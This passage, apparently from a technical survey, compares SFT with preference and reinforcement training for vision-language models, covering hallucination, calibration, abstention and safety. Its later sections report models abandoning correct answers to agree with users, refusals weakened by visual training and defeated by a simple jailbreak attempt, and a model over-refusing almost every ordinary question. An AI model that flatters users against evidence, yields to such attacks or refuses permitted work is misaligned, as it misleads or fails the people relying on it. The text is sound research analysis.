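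Leaderboards help explain why developers choose checkable rewards over preferences, but they explain much less about why some stop at SFT. A developer who cared only about leaderboards would go on to reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which trains a model on much the same kind of question. Most of the recent open models in the previous section were trained this way.

### Uneven returns from preference training

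Developers may also doubt that preference training is worth the effort. MM-RLHF is a good test because it aimed to improve models generally, used human-ranked pairs from many kinds of task, and evaluated the results on 27 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B before and after training on the dataset with MM-DPO.

| Ability | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
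| Conversation | WildVision win rate | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| Conversation | LLaVA-Bench, detailed descriptions | 91.8 | 104.0 |
| General knowledge | MMBench (Chinese) | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| General knowledge | MMStar | 61.8% | 62.6% |
| Reading text | OCRBench | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| Reading text | TextVQA | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| Mathematics | MathVista | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| High-resolution images | MME-RealWorld (English) | 48.4% | 47.0% |
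| Real-world images | RealWorldQA | 66.4% | 65.8% |

On WildVision, where a judge compares the model's answers with a competitor's, the model won more than twice as often as before. Its general knowledge scores barely changed, and its scores on high-resolution and real-world images fell by about a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their data contained too few very high-resolution images, since they had selected images for variety rather than resolution. They also kept the image encoder frozen throughout training, so it could not learn to extract more from detailed images.

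The conversation result also needs some caution, because GPT-4o judged the benchmarks that required a judge and had written some of the answers the model trained on. Part of the improvement may come from sounding more like GPT-4o. The team writes that WildVision win rates rose by at least half, but its table shows this only for the 7B model. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B went from 12.6% to 14.6%, and InternVL-1B from 41.8% to 49.0%. However, InternVL-1B gained 13 points on MMBench, so the method can improve general-knowledge scores even though the 7B model's stayed flat.

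Even if the judge overstated the 7B model's gain in conversation, the gain is evidence against the idea that a vision-language model inherits enough from its language model's preference training. LLaVA-OneVision contains a Qwen2 language model, and Alibaba had already used DPO on text for the chat version of Qwen2, but conversations about images still had plenty of room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues are more pessimistic, and call it unrealistic for now to have small models learn from their own answers. They give two reasons: every sampled answer to some hard questions is wrong, and the reward models of the time, trained mostly on everyday photographs and conversations, were unreliable on charts or mathematics.

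This was a fair reason to hesitate in early 2025, but it is now much weaker for tasks with checkable answers. A rule can be used to score a numerical answer even when the chart is unfamiliar, and GRPO has since improved models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The difficulty remains for open-ended answers.

### Training the same model both ways

Scores from before and after preference training don't show whether more SFT would have helped just as much. To find out, researchers need to train copies of the same starting model with each method.

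Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT with PPO on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. They first gave the model some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. The rewards came from a program that checked the outcome, not from preferences.

One task was a card game in which the model saw four cards and had to combine their values into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in one test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In another version, the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones. The second task was navigating city streets. The test either replaced compass directions with "left" and "right" or moved the model from New York to other cities.

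| Change in the test | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values for picture cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| "Left" and "right" instead of compass directions (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cities other than New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In all four tests, more SFT made the model worse and reinforcement learning made it better. The 2.5% result is probably the easiest to understand, because a model that has learned to answer "northeast" regardless of the instructions will fail when the only valid answers are "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning also made the model better at recognising the cards, while SFT made it worse.

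The title slightly overstates the results. In the card game with images, SFT did poorly even under the training rules, and ten further runs with different settings didn't fix it. The model is very unlikely to have memorised a task it hadn't learned, so at least part of that comparison reflects a failure other than memorisation. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model learned mostly from the many words of reasoning in each example and too little from the few that name the cards.

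Reinforcement learning also depended on repeated checks and prior SFT. The model could try again after the program had checked its answer, and in the text version of the card game, performance under new rules improved by 6.0 points with ten checks but only 0.5 points with one. When the team skipped SFT in the text version, the model rambled, its answers couldn't be scored, and every run failed. After too much SFT, the model settled on the training rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't undo the damage.

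Song and colleagues studied a choice closer to the one developers of general-purpose models face. They joined Qwen2.5 language models of several sizes to SigLIP2 image encoders, trained each combination on 3.2 million ordinary examples, and then compared further training with SFT and with DPO on the same 20,000 images and questions. SFT used only the chosen answers, while DPO also used the rejected ones. Training could update every part of the model, including the image encoder.

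DPO scored higher, mostly on questions that depend on the image. With one of the mid-sized encoders, it led by 4.2 points on questions about charts and text in images and by 2.4 points on questions about objects and space. On questions that rely more on knowledge, the lead could be as small as 0.3 points. DPO also needed less data. A model trained with DPO on 3,000 pairs averaged 60.4, while one fine-tuned on 40,000 examples averaged 59.5.

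The data may have favoured DPO, because it came from the dataset for mixed preference optimisation, which its developers had built for preference training. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with chosen answers of fewer than 30 words, which are closer to typical SFT data. DPO's average lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8 for the smaller of two models and from 1.7 to 0.5 for the larger. On knowledge questions, the larger model did slightly better with SFT. So DPO still has a small advantage when the answers are short, which is also when a rejected answer can add the least.

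DPO's lead over SFT grew when the new data differed from the old. The base models had mostly learned from answers of under 50 words. When 80% of the new examples were long or contained special markers for reasoning, the average score after SFT dropped from 62.2 to 53.2, while the score after DPO stayed about level. Some of this drop may be due to format, since a model that has just learned to write long answers may do badly on tests that expect a word or a letter, but a developer would still notice it.

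To see whether DPO had changed the encoder, the team detached it and trained a simple classifier on its output. For one encoder, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 48.5% after SFT and 50.5% after DPO. The team then froze encoders trained each way and put them into new vision-language models. The average score was 52.4 with the original encoder, 54.6 with the SFT encoder and 55.6 with the DPO encoder. Both kinds of training had included the 3 million ordinary examples, so most of the improvement came without preference data, and DPO added one more point.

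Other algorithms gave similar results. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 65.9 after GRPO and 62.8 after SFT with otherwise identical settings. The team doesn't report the model's score before training, so part of the gap may exist because SFT made the model worse. An older LLaVA model averaged 34.6 after PPO and 33.1 after SFT, but the PPO version had also learned from a larger reward model.

The main limitation of the comparison is that DPO used two answers for every one that SFT used. Song and colleagues acknowledge that giving SFT some negative examples would make the test fairer. This matters less to a developer choosing between the two methods, because the ability to learn from wrong answers is a large part of what DPO offers.

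### Forgetting earlier tasks

SFT can also erase knowledge a model already had. Researchers suspect that reinforcement learning erases less because it trains the model on answers the model would already give, while SFT can push it towards text it would not have produced.

Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this severely in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise 200 categories of image from ImageNet-R, 20 at a time, with five labelled pictures per category and without returning to earlier categories. The rewards were checkable because each picture had a known label. They measured forgetting as the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end of training.

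| Training, one task after another | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 64.5% | 39.8 points |
| GRPO | 74.7% | 20.0 points |
| RaPO | 85.9% | 4.7 points |

GRPO halved the forgetting, but much of it remained. Lou and colleagues noticed that correct answers to the same question could move the model very different distances from its state after the previous task, yet ordinary GRPO rewards them all equally. The model forgot less when the team rewarded only the correct answers that moved it little, and more when they rewarded only those that moved it far.

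Their method, retention-aware policy optimisation (RaPO), turns this into a bonus. For an answer $y$ of $m$ word pieces, the drift and the total reward are

$$D(y) = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_t(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{t-1}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})},\,0\right), \qquad R(y) = R_{\text{task}}(y) + \lambda e^{-\alpha D(y)}$$

where $x$ is the image and question, $\pi_t$ the model in training and $\pi_{t-1}$ a frozen copy from the end of the previous task. With the paper's settings, $\alpha = 20$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a correct answer with a drift of 0.01 earns 1.41, and one with a drift of 0.1 earns 1.07. Both would have earned 1 under GRPO. The usual penalty for drift can't make this distinction as well, because it limits how far the model moves without changing which correct answer it prefers. RaPO also replaces GRPO's standard deviation with a running average that carries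 over between tasks, so that the size of the updates doesn't jump when a new task begins.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *NeurIPS 2026* (2026) that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, had accepted the paper. Its results are strong, but few developers train this way. When the model learned all 200 categories together, SFT reached 89.6% and GRPO 91.5%, so mixing the data removed nearly all the difference. Molmo2 mixes its data in a similar way by including text-only examples. Forgetting was also slight for every method when the categories stayed the same and only the picture style changed. On one such collection, it was 1.3 points for SFT, 0.3 for GRPO and 0.2 for RaPO.

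Developers can reduce forgetting in SFT too. In a test of locating objects, Lou and colleagues added an older technique that keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the previous one. This raised the final score from 7.1 to 13.9, close to GRPO's 14.6 but well below RaPO's 19.3. Forgetting is therefore a good reason to avoid a careless last round of SFT, but a weaker reason to avoid a single round on well-mixed data.

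### Which reasons survive

Given the direct comparisons, it is hard to argue that training beyond SFT has nothing to offer, but it is less clear whether that training must be reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation in the training data and tries to improve SFT by filtering its examples. GRPO already does some filtering, because the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. The paper also cites earlier work in which SFT on a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning, especially for reasoning in small models.

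The most convincing reason to stop at supervised fine-tuning is that a strong teacher model can supply good training answers, at least for a small model. Cost explains why developers avoid human rankings, and the difficulty of tuning DPO explains some of their reluctance to use it, but neither is a reason to rule out a short round of DPO on machine-labelled pairs. The weakest explanation is that the model inherits preferences from its language model, because preferences learned from text leave much room for improvement on images.

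None of the comparisons starts from a model like Molmo2 or MOSS-VL, whose developers put most of their effort into millions of SFT examples. With such a model, DPO's one- or two-point lead in Song and colleagues' experiments might shrink, or it might grow if *Beyond SFT-to-RL* is right that imitation degrades strong models more than weak ones.

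## Effects on truthfulness

Methods built to reduce hallucination, such as RLAIF-V, removed most of the invented objects from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. Preference training meant to improve answers in general has reduced hallucination much less. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision-7B on three hallucination benchmarks before and after training it on the human rankings in MM-RLHF.

| Test | Before | After |
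|---|---|---|
| POPE, absent objects chosen at random | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| POPE, common absent objects | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| POPE, absent objects that often appear with those in the picture | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| MMHal-Bench, average score (0 to 6) | 3.22 | 4.08 |

Object HalBench usually has 300 descriptions, so the drop from 44.0% to 41.7% means about seven fewer contained an invented object. The study's two smaller models improved even less, by 1.7 and 0.3 points.

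### Better answers with as many hallucinations

On MMHal-Bench, the model's average score rose by 0.86 points after training, even though it hallucinated in 37 of 96 answers both before and after. Both results can hold because the score also depends on how informative an answer is, ranging from 3 to 6 for answers without a hallucination and from 0 to 2 for answers with one. For example, if the 59 answers without a hallucination averaged 4.6 before training and 5.4 after it, and the other 37 averaged 1 before and 2 after, the overall average would rise from 3.2 to 4.1 with no change in the number of hallucinated answers.

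For example, a user might ask what the standing man in the boat is doing. The answer "He is fishing" is wrong and tells them little. A longer answer might make the same error but be more informative because it also describes the boat, the water and the other man rowing.

GPT-4o may have graded too generously, both here and on the conversation tests. A more basic explanation is that the preference pairs came from the annotators' overall ranking, so a full answer with a small mistake could rank above a short, correct one.

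### Old models and new ones

Most of the large reductions in hallucination were measured on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* is a rare paper that tests one method on both old and new models. In this method, an image generator draws new pictures from the model's own descriptions of a photograph. A judge model lists what these pictures have in common with the photograph, and the model describes the photograph again with that list as a hint. The judge then picks the best and worst of eight such descriptions as a preference pair for DPO. The table shows the share of descriptions with an invented object.

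| Model | Object HalBench, before and after | AMBER, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.3% → 4.0% | 36.8% → 9.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 11.6% → 9.6% | 8.3% → 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.0% → 7.6% | 26.4% → 23.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.3% → 7.3% | 24.6% → 17.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.6% → 5.0% | 38.8% → 29.4% |

On Object HalBench, the newer models had little room to improve. Qwen2.5-VL's gain was about four descriptions in 300. The developers of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 had already used preference training, so the method added a second round. The AMBER gains are larger, but the paper doesn't report how many real objects the models mentioned, so shorter descriptions could account for some of the improvement.

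In the same experiments, the researchers froze LLaVA-1.5's image encoder after preference training and trained simple classifiers on its output. With eight labelled pictures per category, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.3% to 60.0%. This improvement is far too small to explain a drop in hallucination from 51.3% to 4.0%. Most of that drop must come from how the language model uses the visual information, or from greater caution when the information is weak.

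LLaVA-1.5 also benefited more from learning from its own answers than from the hints. Its rate still fell to 7.6% without the hints, but was 21.6% when the much stronger Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the hinted descriptions instead of LLaVA-1.5.

### Hallucinating less by saying less

Suppose a photograph contains ten objects from a benchmark's list. Before training, a model mentions eight of them and invents two more, so 20% of the objects it mentions are false. After training, it mentions three real objects and invents none. Its hallucination rate is now zero, but it leaves out seven of the ten objects.

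Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, combine the two sides in what they call the Caption Score. It is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and coverage:

$$\text{Caption Score} = \frac{2\,(1-h)\,c}{(1-h)+c}$$

Here $h$ is the share of mentioned objects that are invented, and $c$ is the share of objects in the picture that the model mentions. The example model's score falls from 80 to 46 because a harmonic mean is low when either of its inputs is low.

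However, the score is also biased. A third version of the model that mentions all ten objects and invents three others would score 87, the highest of the three versions, even though it makes the most false claims. A company that indexes photographs for search might want this version, but someone who can't see the picture might prefer the one that mentions three objects and gets them all right.

Results from Qiu and colleagues show why coverage matters. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object from 70.4% to 59.0%, and their own method, DA-DPO, lowered it to 51.8%. But coverage also fell, from 74.8% to 66.5% with DPO and 64.1% with DA-DPO. By the Caption Score formula, both methods made the model worse, lowering its score from about 82 to 77 with DPO and 76 with DA-DPO.

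The same data had the opposite effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its coverage rose from 51.0% to 58.4% with DPO, which raised its Caption Score from about 66 to 72. One possible reason is that the training answers are more detailed than the older model's answers were before DPO, but less detailed than the newer model's were.

### Six methods on one model

Methods are hard to compare across papers because the base models and training data differ. Long and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with each method. For DPO, mDPO and OPA-DPO, they collected the model's own answers and had a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, annotate them. For GRPO and their own method, SCAPO, they scored new answers against a checklist of objects. The table shows some of the results. It includes SymMPO, another variant of DPO, and PhD, a set of questions about images, some of which come with misleading text.

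| Training | AMBER Caption Score | COCO Caption Score | AMBER yes/no accuracy | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9% | 66.6 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8% | 61.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9% | 70.3 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 74.2 | 85.4% | 68.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4% | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8% | 66.6 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4% | 72.6 |

None of the existing methods improved the descriptions much when scoring included coverage. DPO gained about a point on each Caption Score but lost 12 points of yes/no accuracy. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis* reports a similar trade-off. The RLAIF-V version of LLaVA-1.5 invented objects in only 8.6% of its descriptions, but its accuracy on HallusionBench's yes/no questions was 35.1%, compared with 46.8% for the model before preference training. A model can evidently learn to invent fewer objects in its descriptions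 while becoming worse at answering direct questions about the same kind of picture.

OPA-DPO and GRPO lowered the Caption Scores, in GRPO's case because the model's descriptions contained fewer facts. In a separate test, a language model split detailed descriptions into individual facts. The untrained model gave 41.6 facts per description and the GRPO version gave 31.7, about a quarter fewer. A higher share of the GRPO version's facts was true, so GRPO did make the model more faithful.

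There is reason for some caution about these figures because Long and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own method, and OPA-DPO originally relied on GPT-4V to rewrite answers. The results are better evidence that methods can reduce coverage than of their exact ranking.

### Scoring one clause at a time

Long and colleagues trace the loss of coverage to two problems. The first is that most true statements earn no credit under a short checklist. COCO's 80 categories covered an average of only 2.7 of the objects the model mentioned in each description. The team therefore built DOPA, a checklist of 160 kinds of object taken from the model's descriptions. Qwen3.6-27B marked each kind as present or absent in each of 5,000 pictures, making 800,000 judgements. The new checklist covered an average of 5.1 objects per description.

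People checked 30 judgements for each kind of object, and the team revised its instructions until a fresh sample of 30 contained no errors. The procedure is sensible but not very strict, since a sample of 30 can easily contain no errors when the true error rate is 5%.

The second problem is GRPO's shared advantage, which means that one invented object can make the whole description less likely, including everything true in it. SCAPO splits the description into segments of about a clause and gives each its own reward:

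$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it mentions an absent object} \\ +1 & \text{if it mentions a real object for the first time} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats real objects} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it mentions no object on the list} \end{cases}$$

A segment that mentions an object not in the image always gets a reward of −1, even if it also mentions real ones. Training uses this reward directly as the advantage for every word in the segment, then applies the usual clipped update to the model.

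In the boat example, "Two men are in a small boat" and "There is a television on the boat" would each earn +1. The segment with the fishing pole would get −1, without changing the reward for the television sentence. "One is rowing" is true but would get −0.1 because it contains no object. The reward therefore slightly discourages statements about actions, and it does not penalise errors in colour, number or position.

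Rewarding whole descriptions worked less well with every reward the team tried. Penalising only the hallucination rate cut it to 4%, but coverage fell sharply. Rewarding the Caption Score increased coverage but also raised the hallucination rate to 17%.

SCAPO's gains come mostly from covering more of the objects in a picture. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. By the paper's formulas, the trained model therefore mentions 14% more real objects but also invents about 12% more objects per picture. On COCO, the error rate fell from 15.1% to 13.4%, but the number of invented objects works out about the same. The clearest reduction was on MMHal-Bench, where the number of answers containing a hallucination fell from 38 to 32 out of 96.

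The longer checklist mattered as much as the clause-by-clause rewards. Running SCAPO with COCO's own labels raised coverage of COCO objects to 78.8% but coverage on AMBER to only 66.1%, because the model had learned to mention the objects that earned a reward.

Little of the improvement in yes/no accuracy comes from the training. For these questions, the SCAPO model describes the picture first and then uses the description to answer. The untrained model reached 86.9% with the same method, so the training added only half a point. Describing the picture first can improve any model's answers without further training, but the answers take longer.

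On Qwen3-VL, SCAPO raised the AMBER Caption Score from 76.0 to 78.8, less than half the gain on the older model. The training did not noticeably harm general ability, since Qwen2.5-VL's scores on five general benchmarks changed little.

### Agreeing with a false claim

A model can also say something false because the user said it first. *PENDULUM* (2025) calls it sycophancy when a model contradicts the image to agree with the user. In one of its examples, a question about a picture includes the false hint that there are two players, and both models shown accept it.

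*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 1,500 simple multiple-choice questions about images. After a model answered correctly, the user asked it to switch to a wrong answer. LLaVA-1.5 switched 94.6% of the time when the user asked politely. GPT-4V switched 31% of the time when the user asked politely and 57% of the time when the user flatly rejected its answer.

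The team then tried a prompt, SFT and DPO as ways to make LLaVA-1.5 keep its answer when challenged. They also measured how often the model accepted a correction when its first answer was wrong. The last column below shows the difference between the two rates, which is the measure that matters to users.

| Method | Gives in when the user is wrong | Gives in when the user is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
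| None | 94.6% | 98.6% | 4 points |
| Prompt asking for confidence | 87% | 88% | 1 point |
| SFT | 25% | 42% | 17 points |
| DPO | 5% | 2% | −3 points |

DPO nearly eliminated sycophancy by teaching the model to ignore the user, even though the DPO data included dialogues in which the user was right. SFT left more sycophancy but was the only method that made the model noticeably better at telling good corrections from bad ones.

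The comparison isn't quite fair to DPO. The SFT version was trained on 1,000 dialogues of this kind among 664,000 ordinary examples, while the DPO version was trained on 10,000 of them and nothing else. Using fewer of them might have done less damage. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) reports a milder form of the same problem with SFT, which lowered both sycophancy and the acceptance of valid corrections. The paper's own method, which has the model describe the image and reflect on the user's opinion before answering, reduced this trade-off.

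All of this training deliberately targeted sycophancy, but ordinary preference training could increase it, because people often like to hear that they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves, for text models, that optimising a reward increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that DPO and six related methods can produce sycophancy even from data with no visible examples of flattery. Filtering worked only if they removed a large part of the data, because the signal was spread so thinly across it.

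No published study appears to measure sycophancy about images before and after general preference training. The closest evidence comes from Long and colleagues' results on two parts of the PhD test, where misleading text accompanies the question. Following misleading text is much like giving in to a person, though the two failures aren't the same. DPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 68.2 to 52.9 on one part and from 62.1 to 52.4 on the other, while mDPO, which trains the model to depend on the image, raised both scores.

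### Admitting that the picture doesn't show it

Some questions cannot be answered from the image, such as why a group of elephants has gathered by the water. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 such questions, which depend on missing context, rest on a false premise, call for a subjective judgement or are too vague. On average, the 28 models tested declined to answer only 21.3% of them.

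That figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer, which removed the easy cases. About a third of the questions are subjective, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things, and many users would prefer an opinion to a refusal.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three models on 10,000 examples with SFT and several preference methods, then tested them on 900 of these questions with new images. ORPO and SimPO are related to DPO but need no reference model, and ORPO includes an SFT loss. The last row shows results for the original models with an added instruction to decline when the image lacks evidence.

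| Version | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| Original with instruction | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |

SFT taught all three models to decline, but DPO taught only one. ORPO's results suggest that the models learned to decline mostly through imitation, since ORPO is the only preference method here with an SFT loss. This makes sense because a model that rarely declines has to learn a new kind of answer, and SFT directly raises the probability of that answer. For the InternVL models, adding one sentence to the prompt worked at least as well as DPO.

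A model can have a high refusal rate without detecting what is missing. After SFT, up to 31% of InternVL3-2B's responses both refused and attempted an answer, as did up to 24% of Qwen2.5-VL's after DPO. In an extreme case reported in *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA correctly rejected 96.7% of unanswerable questions but also labelled almost every ordinary question unanswerable.

Suresh and colleagues checked for unnecessary refusals by asking each trained model to describe 176 pictures, and none refused. But requests for descriptions are among the easiest to answer. A harder test would use questions that look unanswerable but can be answered. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) comes closer with spatial questions, some of which have no answer because one object hides another. No model in that test both identified more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was right in more than 55% of its refusals.

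Part of the difficulty may be that a model can recognize an unanswerable question but still fail to decline it. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) distinguishes between judging whether a question is answerable when asked and declining to answer without being prompted to. It also warns that some benchmarks contain cues that reveal which questions are unanswerable. In one, the unanswerable questions came with tables that had blank cells, and a simple classifier could identify these questions with over 99% accuracy without reading them. Training on such data would teach a model to look for blank cells.

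### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. Preference training tends to worsen calibration in text models. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the small text model Qwen3-4B was well calibrated after SFT, while reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made its calibration worse.

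The loss functions may explain this. Suppose "yes" is correct for 70% of a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. If the wrong answer is always the rejected one, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(\text{margin})$ is 0.7, so the margin is 0.85. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of "yes". With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, the log-odds would have to rise by 0.85 / 0.05 = 17, which would make an initially undecided model practically certain. Training normally stops long before this point, but every step pushes the model toward it.

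Reward models can also train a model to be overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models for PPO favoured confident answers whether or not they were right.

No published study appears to compare a vision-language model's calibration before and after ordinary preference training. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) comes closest, but it trains a model specifically to state its confidence, first with SFT and then with SimPO. On AMBER's questions about attributes, SFT raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%, and SimPO raised it to 80.9%. SimPO also lowered precision from 82.3% to 77.5% and raised recall from 77.2% to 87.0%, so it mostly traded false negatives for false positives. Ordinary preference training probably makes vision-language models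 overconfident, as it does text-only models, because the losses are the same.

### Models that stop at supervised fine-tuning

The best way to estimate what SFT-only models are missing is to look at a recent one that researchers then trained on preferences. Kimi-VL-A3B probably qualifies, since its standard version stops at SFT. It already hallucinated few everyday objects, and preference training reduced the share of its AMBER descriptions with a hallucinated object by about a quarter. DA-DPO produced a similar reduction in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, another model without preference training on images, but its coverage fell by a seventh. Developers who stop at SFT therefore probably accept some avoidable errors in long descriptions, though fewer than the results for LLaVA-1.5 suggest.

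For false claims and unanswerable questions, the content of the training examples seems to matter more than whether there is a preference stage. A developer can add dialogues with mistaken users, or questions that the picture doesn't answer, to the SFT data. In the direct comparisons, SFT on such examples taught the models to decline more reliably than DPO did, and LLaVA-1.5 accepted valid corrections more readily after SFT than after DPO. An SFT-only model trained without such examples is unlikely to do either well, and a general preference dataset may not supply them.

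## Effects on safety

A safe model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and researchers measure the two abilities separately. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer. Researchers often call it the attack success rate, even when nobody has tried to trick the model. The *refusal rate* is the share of all requests that the model declines, and the *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that it declines. A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero, so that rate means little without the over-refusal rate.

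The reported rate of harmful compliance also depends on how researchers classify answers. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests, refuses 80, gives a harmful answer to 12 and gives an off-topic answer to the other 8. A judge that reads the answers would report 12% harmful compliance, while a program that searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" would report 20%, because it counts any answer without a recognisable refusal as compliance.

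### How visual training weakens refusals

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested how well a language model still refuses harmful requests after visual training. They gave the same text-only requests to LLaVA-1.5 and to Vicuna, the language model it is built on. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models, including two retrained versions of LLaVA. In the last column, the requests included a simple attempt to talk the model out of refusing.

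| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 9.5% | 74.0% | 69.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.5% | 91.2% | 78.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 without flagged training examples | 22.5% | 83.1% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 after safety fine-tuning | 6.0% | 80.8% | 13.1% |

LLaVA answered almost three times as many harmful requests as Vicuna, but it also answered more harmless ones. Visual training seems to have made the model more likely to answer requests of any kind. This is expected from the supervised fine-tuning loss, since nearly every example in LLaVA's training data pairs a question with an answer rather than a refusal.

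A language model can lose refusals it learned from preference training when it is built into a vision-language model. MiniGPT-v2 contains Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. In one test, Llama 2 Chat answered none of the plainly harmful requests, while MiniGPT-v2 answered 19%.

Part of the cause was harmful training data. A safety classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples, including sexual material and insults to religions. Retraining without them helped only partly, so Zong and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data isn't enough. Cleaning looks somewhat more effective in their results for the 13-billion-parameter model, which answered 10.0% of XSTest's harmful requests with the original data and 6.5% with the cleaned data. That is close to Vicuna's 5.5%, though the model remained easier to attack. The classifier probably also missed some harmful examples, so the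 experiment can't show exactly how much damage the harmless ones do.

Images also create a problem that the language model never faced. The harm may be in the picture, as with a hateful meme, in a harmful request about an innocent picture, or only in the combination of the two. For example, a user might send a photograph of a boat chained up beside a "Private property" sign and ask how to get the lock off. The photograph is harmless, and the question could come from an owner who has lost the key, but together they look like a request for help with a theft.

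Ji and colleagues tested models on the questions they wrote for Safe RLHF-V, with and without the accompanying images. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time when it saw only the text and 27.6% when it also saw the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rose from 34.9% to 56.5%. Some of the increase may simply be because a model can't give harmful details about "this" if it doesn't know what "this" is. Still, a text-only safety test would have made Qwen2-VL-7B look much safer than it was.

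### Restoring refusals with supervised fine-tuning

To repair the damage, Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 training examples based on 2,000 images. GPT-4V wrote the questions and answers. Each of the 977 harmful images has one question, with an answer that explains what is wrong. Each of the 1,023 harmless images has two questions, a harmless one with an ordinary answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Using the same image for both is sensible because the model can't learn to refuse just by recognising certain kinds of image.

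The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on these examples and 5,000 ordinary ones from its original training data, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. On VLGuard's test questions, the fine-tuned model answered 0.9% of harmful requests about harmless images, down from 87.5%. For harmful images, the share fell from 72.6% to 0.2%. On XSTest, the fine-tuned model refused more harmful requests than Vicuna and fewer harmless ones. Mixing the safety examples into LLaVA's normal fine-tuning worked about as well, even though they made up well under 1% of the data.

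These results are remarkable for so little data, and human evaluators broadly confirmed them. In a small blind comparison of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers before and after safety training, three evaluators preferred the later answers more than 90% of the time when the request was harmful. They had no clear preference when it was harmless. The training also carried over to at least one kind of harm it didn't cover. After the team removed all privacy examples from a training sample of 500 images, the model still refused every privacy-related harmful image in the test.

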